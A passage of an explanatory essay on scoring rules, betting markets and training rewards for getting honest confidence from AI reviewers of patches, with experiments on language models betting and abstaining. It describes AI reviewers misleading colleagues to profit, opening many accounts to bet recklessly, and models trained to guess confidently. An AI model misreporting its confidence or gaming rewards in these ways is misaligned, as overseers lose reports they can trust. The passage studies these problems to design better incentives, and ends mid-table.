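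That is half of what the same misreport costs under the Brier score, and the resemblance is exact. Averaged over the possible prices, the reviewer's profit is r − r²/2 if the patch passes and −r²/2 if it fails. Both cases fit the formula

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{outcome} - (r-\text{outcome})^2\right]$$

The reported probability affects the payoff only through the squared error, so the random-price bet is equivalent to a Brier score scaled by one half. In Savage's construction, this score comes from the convex function G(r) = r²/2.

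The same reasoning applies to any proper score. At each price q, the reviewer faces a bet of the kind Ramsey and de Finetti considered, which shows only whether its belief is above or below that price. A single reported probability settles the reviewer's choice at every price at once. An organiser can draw some prices more often than others, or sell more tickets at them, and each such choice produces a proper score. Selling tickets in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), so that most have prices near 0 or 1, gives the logarithmic score, which is why that score penalises mistakes about very small probabilities so heavily. Selling tickets only at 80 cents gives the simple choice that began this section. Hanson traces the equivalence between scoring one report and offering a schedule of bets to Savage's 1971 paper.

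When the reviewer pays in money, the random-price bet has the usual problem that attitudes to risk distort the report. A reviewer with logarithmic utility who owns $100 and believes 90% would pay at most about $80 for a $100 ticket, and so would report 80%. As in the binarized scoring rule, the remedy is to replace dollars with chances of a fixed prize. The computer draws q and compares it with the reported probability r. If q is at most r, the reviewer gets the prize if the patch passes. If q is higher, the reviewer gets a q chance of the prize. *Explaining the BDM* notes that methods of this family assume only that people never choose a gamble that another option dominates. It favours presenting the method as a list of choices. For a reviewer, each row would offer a choice between the prize if the patch passes and a stated chance of the prize, starting at 1% and rising, and the computer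 would pick one row to count.

With a hundred patches, a separate prize for each would make attitudes to risk matter again, because the total winnings could vary. *M Equilibrium* (2018), an experiment on how people predict their opponents in games, explains that under its version of the binarized rule, paying for every prediction keeps honesty optimal only for risk-neutral players, while paying for one prediction chosen at random keeps it optimal for other players too.

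### Paying for an improvement on the last report

A maintainer could pay each of ten reviewers by a scoring rule, but this would cost ten times as much as paying one, even if all ten said the same thing. A betting market avoids this expense because the traders pay one another. But its price is a group estimate and may not match any one trader's belief. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, point out that a trader who agrees with the current price has no reason to trade, and that a well-informed trader may lack the money to move it. With few traders, there may be nobody to bet against.

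Hanson proposed a market scoring rule to get around these problems. The sponsor publishes an initial probability. Anyone may replace the current report with their own, and at settlement they receive the score of their report minus the score of the report they replaced. They can't change the earlier report's score, so they do best by maximising their own, which under a strictly proper scoring rule means reporting what they believe.

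Suppose a forecast's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The sponsor sets the starting probability at 50%, one reviewer moves it to 60%, and another moves it to 90%.

| Change of report | Points if the patch passes | Points if the patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | +18.23 | −22.31 |
| 60% to 90% | +40.55 | −138.63 |
| Total paid by the sponsor | +58.78 | −160.94 |

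The total depends only on the initial and final reports, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. The sponsor would pay the same if a hundred reviewers had made the move from 50% to 90% in small steps. The sponsor loses the most when the final report gives 100% to the right answer. With two outcomes and a start at 50%, that loss is 100 × ln 2, or 69.31 points. This is an instance of the general limit that *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) gives for this logarithmic rule.

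The same rule can run as an automated seller of tickets that raises its price with every purchase. The reviewer who moved the report from 50% to 60% could instead have bought 40.5 tickets, each worth one point if the patch passes. The tickets would cost 22.3 points in total, leaving a profit of 18.2 points if the patch passes and a loss of 22.3 if it fails, as in the table. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the rule as working like a simple scoring rule when few people take part and like an automated market maker when many do.

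The logarithmic version also helps when a patch depends on several linked claims. A reviewer might know how likely the patch is to pass if a database upgrade succeeds, but nothing about the upgrade itself. The reviewer can then bet that the patch will pass if the upgrade succeeds, without changing the market's probability for the upgrade. Hanson proves that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. The sponsor pays nothing extra to cover the combinations, but calculating the new prices can become very slow.

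Honesty is guaranteed only for someone who reports once. A reviewer who can report again may gain by misleading the others first. Suppose a reviewer believes the probability is 90% but moves the report from 50% to 30%. A colleague who trusts that move lowers the report further, to 20%, and the first reviewer then raises it to 90%. By its own belief, the first reviewer expects about 72 points from this, compared with 37 for going straight to 90%. The extra points come at the expense of the colleague who trusted the false report. The maintainer can prevent this by allowing each reviewer only one report, but then reviewers can't make later corrections.

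A reviewer who agrees with the current report still earns nothing by repeating it, even with useful evidence to add. Hossain and colleagues propose rewarding the evidence as well, by reducing the multiplier on the logarithmic score as good evidence accumulates. If a reviewer leaves the report at 60% but submits evidence that reduces the multiplier from 100 to 90, the reviewer gains 5.1 points if the patch passes and 9.2 if it fails. The scheme needs someone to judge how good the evidence is. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model and letting participants stake money to dispute its verdicts.

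### Reviewers who bet against each other

If no sponsor is willing to pay, the reviewers have to fund one another's rewards. In the scheme of Lambert and colleagues, each reviewer puts down a stake and reports a probability. At settlement, reviewer i with stake mᵢ makes a profit of

$$m_i\left(s_i - \frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right)$$

where s is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, with higher being better. Each point staked earns the reviewer's own score minus the stake-weighted average score. The profits add up to zero, so the pot pays out exactly what went in.

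Two reviewers each stake 10 points. One reports 0.9 and the other 0.6, and each report's score is one minus its squared error.

| | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 0.9 report | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score of the 0.6 report | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average score | 0.915 | 0.415 |
| Profit of the 0.9 reviewer | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Profit of the 0.6 reviewer | −0.75 | +2.25 |

If both reviewers report honestly, the 0.9 reviewer expects 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.45 points. The 0.6 reviewer expects −0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 2.25, which is also 0.45. If the first reviewer believed 0.9 but reported 0.8, it would expect only 0.40. Over many such patches, the 0.9 reviewer gains points if more than 75% of them pass, and the 0.6 reviewer gains points if fewer do.

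A reviewer does best by reporting honestly because it can't control the other scores, and raising its own score by one unit raises the average by only its share of the pot, which is less than one. In the example, each reviewer supplies half the pot, so half of any change in its score reaches its profit per point staked. A reviewer who supplied 90% would keep only a tenth of the change, because its own score would have 90% of the weight in the average.

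Lambert and colleagues also show that a reviewer gains nothing by splitting its stake among several accounts that make the same report. This matters because AI agents can easily run many copies of themselves. Lambert and colleagues then prove that, among schemes with smooth payouts, only this family has all five of these properties: it pays out exactly what it collects, treats all reviewers alike, rewards honesty, gives no advantage to such splitting, and ensures that when one reviewer raises its own expected profit by changing its report, no other reviewer's expected profit rises. For two reviewers with equal stakes, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that the fifth property follows from the first.

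These properties limit how much anyone can win or lose. In the example, at most 2.25 of the 20 points in the pot change hands. No reviewer can profit by more than its stake, and anyone who reports a probability other than 0 or 1 always gets part of the stake back. To raise the amounts at risk, Lambert and colleagues suggest tossing a coin to choose between the usual score and an all-or-nothing score for being on the right side of 50%. Honesty remains strictly best because the usual score counts half the time and the all-or-nothing score never rewards a misreport.

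Each reviewer expects to win 0.45 points from the other, and they can't both be right. If the 0.9 reviewer respected its colleague's judgement, learning of the 0.6 report should make it less confident, and two perfectly rational reviewers who started from the same assumptions would have no reason to bet. Lambert and colleagues reply that people do bet in such situations, because they start from different assumptions or are overconfident. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), a later version of the work, states that the scheme is for people whose beliefs don't change in response to what others do. For people whose beliefs do change, honest reporting may not be quite optimal, though Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) note in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that the bias shrinks as the number of participants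 grows.

When participants disagree, another participant can also secure a profit whatever the outcome by choosing a report within a certain range, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. Suppose a third reviewer learns of the 0.9 and 0.6 reports, stakes 10 points and reports 0.75 without looking at the patch. If the patch passes, its squared error is 0.0625, compared with an average of 0.085 for the other two. If the patch fails, its error is 0.5625 and theirs averages 0.585. Either way it makes 0.15 points. If it had examined the patch and concluded that the chance of passing was 90%, reporting 0.9 would earn it 0.30 points on average, so honesty still has the higher expected profit. But a reviewer might prefer the certain 0.15 to avoid risk or the work of examining the patch.

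The stakes themselves say little about confidence. A reviewer who expects to beat the average always expects to gain by staking more, so its best stake is the maximum allowed, and otherwise its best stake is zero. Luo and colleagues fix this by comparing each reviewer with the others only and subtracting a charge that grows with the square of the stake. If a reviewer expects to outscore the others by A, and the charge is c times the squared stake, its expected profit is

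$$A\,m - c\,m^2$$

which is highest at m = A/(2c). With c = 0.005, a reviewer who believes 0.9 and faces a colleague reporting 0.6 expects an advantage of 0.09 and stakes 9 points. Against a colleague at 0.8, it stakes only 1. The stake therefore measures how much better the reviewer expects to do than its colleagues, while the report gives its probability. An overconfident reviewer will stake too much.

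After this change, the pot may no longer balance, and the organiser has to cover any shortfall. With scores between 0 and 1 and c = 0.005, the shortfall can't exceed 50 points, however many reviewers take part. One version of the scheme also removes the guaranteed gain. It compares the third reviewer with the score of the others' pooled report, 0.75, instead of with the average of their scores, so copying the pool earns nothing before the charge and loses points after it.

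### Points instead of money

Many forecasting projects let people bet points that they can't exchange for cash. DAGGRE, a prediction market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013, had about 300 users a month. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE's users received $3,000 a month, regardless of performance. The plan for its successor, SciCast, was to attract ten times as many users and pay them nothing.

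Such markets can produce good forecasts. Hanson cites play-money markets that predicted film revenues and scientific progress well. But accurate prices don't show that each person's bet faithfully reflected their belief, because a price can be accurate even if many of the traders were careless or bluffing.

The formulas in this section apply to points as well as dollars, provided the reporter wants a higher expected number of points. Points fit the theory better in one respect, because people are cautious with money they need for rent or savings, but few people need points for anything. The organiser can also see a reporter's whole points balance, but usually doesn't know how much money a person betting dollars has.

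The organiser doesn't know why the reporter wants points, and the best stake depends on the reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with 100 points and bets at even odds on ten patches in turn, believing that each has a 60% chance of passing. If it wants its points to grow steadily, it stakes the Kelly fraction, 20% of its balance, each time. If it wants the highest expected total, it stakes everything each time, which gives an expected final balance of about 619 points but a 99.4% chance of finishing with none. A reviewer that cares only about coming first on a leaderboard may choose a different stake, because prizes for rank change both the best stake and the best report.

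Free points also weaken the threat of losing. Someone with no points left has nothing more to lose, and someone who can open new accounts, each with a fresh allowance, can bet recklessly on all of them and keep the one that does best. The protection Lambert and colleagues proved does not apply here, because it covers splitting a fixed stake among accounts, not collecting a new allowance with each.

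Points can serve as a track record if reporters keep the same account from one question to the next. Luo and colleagues analyse a variant in which reporters stake all their accumulated points on each question, assuming that everyone reports honestly. Good forecasters then gain influence over the group's estimate at the expense of poor ones, and the points-weighted average of the reports equals that given by Bayesian model averaging, a standard way of weighting forecasters by how well each has predicted so far.

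It is unclear whether points are worth anything to a language model. A developer can make them matter by using them as a reward in training. If they exist only in the prompt, like the invented currency that models staked in the LLMCoin experiment, the incentive works only to the extent that the model acts as though it wanted them.

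## What language models do when asked to bet

The size of a language model's bets may show how confident it is, if the model acts as though it wants the invented coins it is betting. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this with a currency called LLMCoin, in a small pilot run by hand through chat websites.

### The LLMCoin pilot

Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Gemma 2 2B got 22% right and Claude 3 Haiku got 38%. The other four, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got between 90% and 97%. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each of the six had answered each question correctly. These predictors saw the question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. They made their predictions in four rounds of 25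 questions and learned after each round which answers had been correct.

Each predictor went through all the questions six times. In three runs it only predicted "correct" or "incorrect". In the other three it also bet on every prediction at even odds, staking between 1 and 100,000 coins from an initial 1,000,000. The total staked in a round couldn't exceed the predictor's balance, and the goal given in the prompt was to finish with as many coins as possible. This produced 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without.

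The predictions with bets were right 81.5% of the time and those without 79.1%. With only nine runs of each kind, the difference could be chance (p = .089). Todasco puts more weight on the stakes:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

A prediction of "correct" doesn't show whether the predictor is 55% or 95% sure, and Todasco argues that the size of the stake does. Larger stakes in the table went with better predictions, which is evidence of resolution. The table can't show calibration, because a stake of 40,000 coins doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Todasco also never asked the predictors for probabilities, so the pilot can't show whether betting revealed anything that asking directly wouldn't have.

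Stakes also grew because predictors had more coins to bet, regardless of their confidence in any particular answer. Each round had 150 bets, so a predictor with 1,000,000 coins could stake at most 6,667 on average in the first round. By the start of the fourth round, the average balance was 4.3 million, enough for an average stake of about 28,700. Over the same rounds, accuracy in the betting runs rose from 75.3% to 87.2%. A predictor that always divided its whole balance equally among its bets would therefore have seemed to bet more when it was more likely to be right. This could explain much of the gap between 76% and 89% in the table, but not the 98.8%, which is well above the average accuracy in any round. Comparing large and small stakes within the same round would show how much of the link between stake and accuracy remains, but Todasco reports the figures only for all rounds together.

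The predictors also did not bet to maximise their expected coins. In the first round, that would have meant staking 100,000 on each of the ten surest predictions and the minimum on the rest. The predictors spread their coins much more widely, and one of Qwen's runs staked a single coin on every question in that round. Their stakes carried information partly because they did not follow the instruction exactly. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, relies on the same tendency. In one of its tests, a model stakes 1 to 10 points on its own answer at even odds. A model maximising its expected score would stake only 1 or 10.

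A simple rule, always predicting "correct" for the four strong models and "incorrect" for the two weak ones, would have scored 86%, better than the predictors' average with or without bets. The predictors had to learn which models were weak as they went along, and some of the betting runs seem to have ended up with exactly this rule. One of Mistral's betting runs predicted failure for both weak models on all 100 questions. It scored 80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3% in the last three rounds, and two other betting runs, one by Mistral and one by Qwen, had the same three scores.

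Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds with bets, and by 2.9 without them (p = .011). The betting runs started 4.1 points lower, which accounts for about a third of their gain. The stakes may have helped the predictors learn, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt without bets described the predictor as a careful forecaster, while the betting prompt described it as an expert gambler and reported its balance after every round.

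### Asking for a probability and a stake together

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models search the web about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches. Each model then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of pretend money at a bookmaker's odds. Having both the probabilities and the bets allows the comparison that the LLMCoin pilot left out.

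| Model | Average Brier score | Bets placed | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 | −18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | +4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | +10% |

These Brier scores add up the squared differences between forecast and result for all three outcomes, so a forecaster who always gave each outcome one third would score 0.667. The bookmaker's odds, converted to probabilities, scored 0.469. The four models forecast about equally well and chose the same outcome as most likely in 92% of matches, but they bet very differently.

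Claude staked more when it was less confident. This can be sensible at a bookmaker's odds, because the best stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the one the odds imply. A team with a 30% chance of winning is a good bet if the odds imply 20%, and a team with an 80% chance is a bad one if they imply 85%. In LLMCoin every bet was at even odds, so greater confidence always meant a larger gap, but that isn't always true at a bookmaker's odds. Anyone who took Claude's stakes as a measure of its confidence would have had it backwards, even though its stated probabilities were as good as any other model's.

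Grok's stakes closely followed its confidence, but they had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap between its probability and the market's. Ding and colleagues describe its betting as Kelly-like because of the close link to confidence. However, a Kelly bettor stakes nothing when its probability matches the price, and Grok bet on every match. Gemini also bet on nearly every match. The models' probabilities closely followed the market's and the bookmaker kept a margin of about 5%, so many of these bets probably had a negative expected return even under the models' own probabilities.

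The returns are weak evidence of the models' judgement. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the four models made. In a tournament with more upsets, Claude's bets on underdogs might have come out ahead.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

In the World Cup test, each model gave its probability and its bet in the same reply, so it could adjust one to match the other. Pal and colleagues asked for the two in separate conversations. They first used a fair coin to check that their seven models could size a bet. They gave each model $100 to bet, a market price of 25% or 75% for heads, and either linear or logarithmic utility to maximise. At a price of 25%, the best bet on heads is the whole $100 under linear utility and $33.33 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5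 Flash got every version exactly right. Only Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, backed the wrong side in any version.

The models did much worse on 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose crowd forecasts served as the market odds. No model picked the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models picked the other side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been.

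Each model chose largely the same sides under both kinds of utility, so these bets were not random. Seeing the market odds may have changed the models' probabilities, but moving part of the way towards the market would make a bet smaller without switching its side. A model that adopted the market's probability almost entirely would have no good reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, the model's choice would then depend on something else, such as a tendency to back the favourite. Asking for the model's probability both before and after showing it the odds would show how much of the gap comes from seeing them.

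Pal and colleagues found similar gaps without any betting. In one test, models answering trivia questions could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, tool use was almost unrelated to confidence. In another test, a user told the model its answer was wrong. GPT-4o tended to stand by the answers it was surer of, scoring 0.84 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

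Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, compared with 0.51 between consistency and performance on the task. The correlation with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 depending on the test, and with only seven models, even 0.69 could be due to chance. The results still show that a developer can't assume a model will act on its confidence because it is well calibrated on a quiz.

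A model's action may not match its reported probability, either because it chose the wrong action for the probability it has or because it acted on a different probability from the one it reported. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these causes by giving GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities, without the original evidence, and asking for the best action. With a medium amount of reasoning, its choices agreed with those probabilities every time. This suggests that the mismatches that remain when the model reports and acts in separate sessions come mainly from its using different probabilities in each. Without reasoning, agreement was 88% when the model was given its probabilities, and between 87% and 90% across all versions of the test.

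The gap also seems to be smaller in more capable models. For several kinds of decision, Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability at which a model switched from one action to the other, and compared it with the switching point that the instructions implied. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, while Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B followed them less closely. Smolin and Wilder note that a model that is more reluctant to act when the decision is a bet could be averse to risk. Games seem to be harder, as both *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) report gaps between belief and action. The second paper found one even when the model had already stated its estimate.

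### Whether confidence causes the choice

A model's actions can depend on its confidence without matching it exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering a question and abstaining, which resembles deciding whether to bet. They gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain if no answer was clearly right.

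GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted whether it would do so far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and ten more percentage points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each answer in words, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain", and these ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for the token probabilities. The other three models behaved similarly. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

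To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside one of the open models, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and on questions where it preferred answering only slightly. They averaged the activity for each group, then used the difference between the averages to shift the model's activity towards low or high confidence on 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it hard towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it hard towards high confidence.

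The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is partly true by construction, because Gemma's choice was whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability from "abstain" to the answers is almost the same as making it answer. The researchers had also built the direction from Gemma's preference for answering over abstaining. The direction clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents a general sense of confidence that would also govern the size of a bet.

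In a final test, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The wording that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. A maintainer who sets a threshold for an AI reviewer would also have to check that the reviewer responds to it.

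The evidence on whether actions reveal confidence comes from models of quite different ages:

| Source | Models | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todasco | 2025 or earlier: Grok 4, Qwen 3 Max | The largest stakes were right 99% of the time | Stakes grew with the balance, and nobody asked for probabilities |
| Pal and colleagues | 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The stronger models sized bets on a coin perfectly | Bets matched beliefs at most 79% of the time |
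| Kumaran and colleagues | 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B | Confidence predicted abstention, and steering changed it | The models abstained but placed no bets |
| Ding and colleagues | 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Three models staked more when more confident | Claude did the opposite |
| *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* | 2026: GPT-5.5 | With reasoning, choices always fitted the supplied probabilities | Without reasoning, about one in eight did not |

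The worst mismatches come from the older models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the LLMCoin pilot or the Metaculus bets on models from 2026. For now, a maintainer who wants a probability from a current model should ask for one and let the model reason before it answers. A bet is more useful for checking that probability than for replacing it.

### Betting on one's own work

Even a stake that matches a model's confidence is misleading if the model is overconfident, and models seem especially prone to overconfidence when judging themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate six policy questions in pairs. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately placed a "bet" from 0 to 100 on winning. The number was its estimated chance of winning, so this was closer to asking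 for a probability than to real betting.

| Debate | Average after first speech | Average after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Between copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Between copies that knew their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Between copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances should average 50% throughout. A debater may have good reason to raise its estimate after a strong exchange, but its opponent should then lower its own. In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. This overconfidence is measurable without deciding who won, which is useful because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

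Prasad and Nguyen also cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, so the models' opening overconfidence is not unusual. The rise in the models' confidence during the debate was easier to reduce. It was only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, when they were prompted to consider why their opponent might win.

One cause may be that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, meaning the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's and asked six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families how likely it was to be correct. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice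 test.

Models were more confident on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. The gap was 16 points when confidence was measured from token probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2 the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers inserted each of the four options, so the models were often rating answers they would not have chosen. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's.

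The bias is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It also appeared on arithmetic problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, with average gaps of 7 to 20 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident it is, which requires no retraining.

For a coding agent, this would mean showing it the finished patch as someone else's work before asking for a probability or a stake. That should help, but it won't be enough, because the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested were still badly overconfident when inspecting patches written by a separate agent.

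## Scores used as training rewards

There are three ways to apply a payoff to a language model. Someone writing a prompt can promise the model points, as in the LLMCoin prompts. A developer can use the points as a reward in training, or compare several finished models and release the one that scores highest.

Points in a prompt are only more text for the model to respond to. They may change its next answer, but they don't change its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to any text). Training changes the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely. This works even if no prompt mentions points. In principle it also makes attitudes to risk irrelevant, since the algorithm is designed to maximize the average reward. Selecting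 among models by their scores doesn't change their parameters, but it affects which model people use. If developers keep selecting on the same test, each generation of models will suit that test better.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The most common scoring scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by giving it and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, even after training meant to prevent it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

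Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which counts a patch as right if it passes the tests. A model that admits when it doesn't know will therefore score lower on these benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They conclude that adding a special test for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

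Right-or-wrong rewards can also distort a model's token probabilities. If a model answers "true" with probability r and "false" otherwise, its expected reward is the same as under the linear score, so training pushes r towards 0% or 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that this reward will make models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. GPT-4's training also rewarded answers that people preferred, so right-or-wrong rewards may not be the only cause.

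The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) A coding agent that is 80% sure of its patch expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for submitting it. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline.

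Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be stated openly and included in mainstream benchmarks. With a hidden penalty, a bold model does best if the penalty is small and a cautious one if it is large, whereas a stated threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

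A threshold stated in a prompt is only an instruction, which a model may not follow, unless developers also train or select models on the resulting scores. Gemma, for example, hardly responded to the first threshold wording that Kumaran and colleagues tried. Like a bet at fixed odds, a decision to answer also reveals only that the model's confidence is above the threshold t.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

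A model that states a probability gives more information than one that only answers or abstains. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, give an answer, and then state their confidence r in it. The reward was

$$\text{outcome} - (r - \text{outcome})^2$$

This is a point for being right, minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

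$$p - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2 = p^2 - (r-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when r = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Other proper scores may not work here, because the model controls the answer as well as the confidence. It can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The point for being right has to outweigh that temptation. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest report earns on average

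$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.3 this is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0. The table shows average rewards for honest reports, including the rewards if the developer doubles the Brier penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correct minus Brier | Correct minus twice Brier | Correct minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
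| 0% (surely wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition on the bonus for a right answer. At the same reported confidence r, a right answer can incur a larger penalty than a wrong one, and the bonus must be at least as large as the difference for every r. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − r)² − r² = 1 − 2r, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as r approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough unless the developer limits how low r can go.

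The Brier reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the threshold scheme over many thresholds produces rewards that favour both right answers and honest confidence. The average equals the Brier reward when the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common, and the model counts as answering if its stated confidence is above t. A model that states 60% confidence then answers in 84% of draws. Averaged over all draws, it gains 0.84 points if it is right and loses 0.36 if it is wrong, exactly as it would under the Brier reward.

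### Accuracy and calibration before and after training

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. Another version learned from 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each version on its own kind of question and on several others, such as trivia and science.

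The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar reports. An ECE of 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
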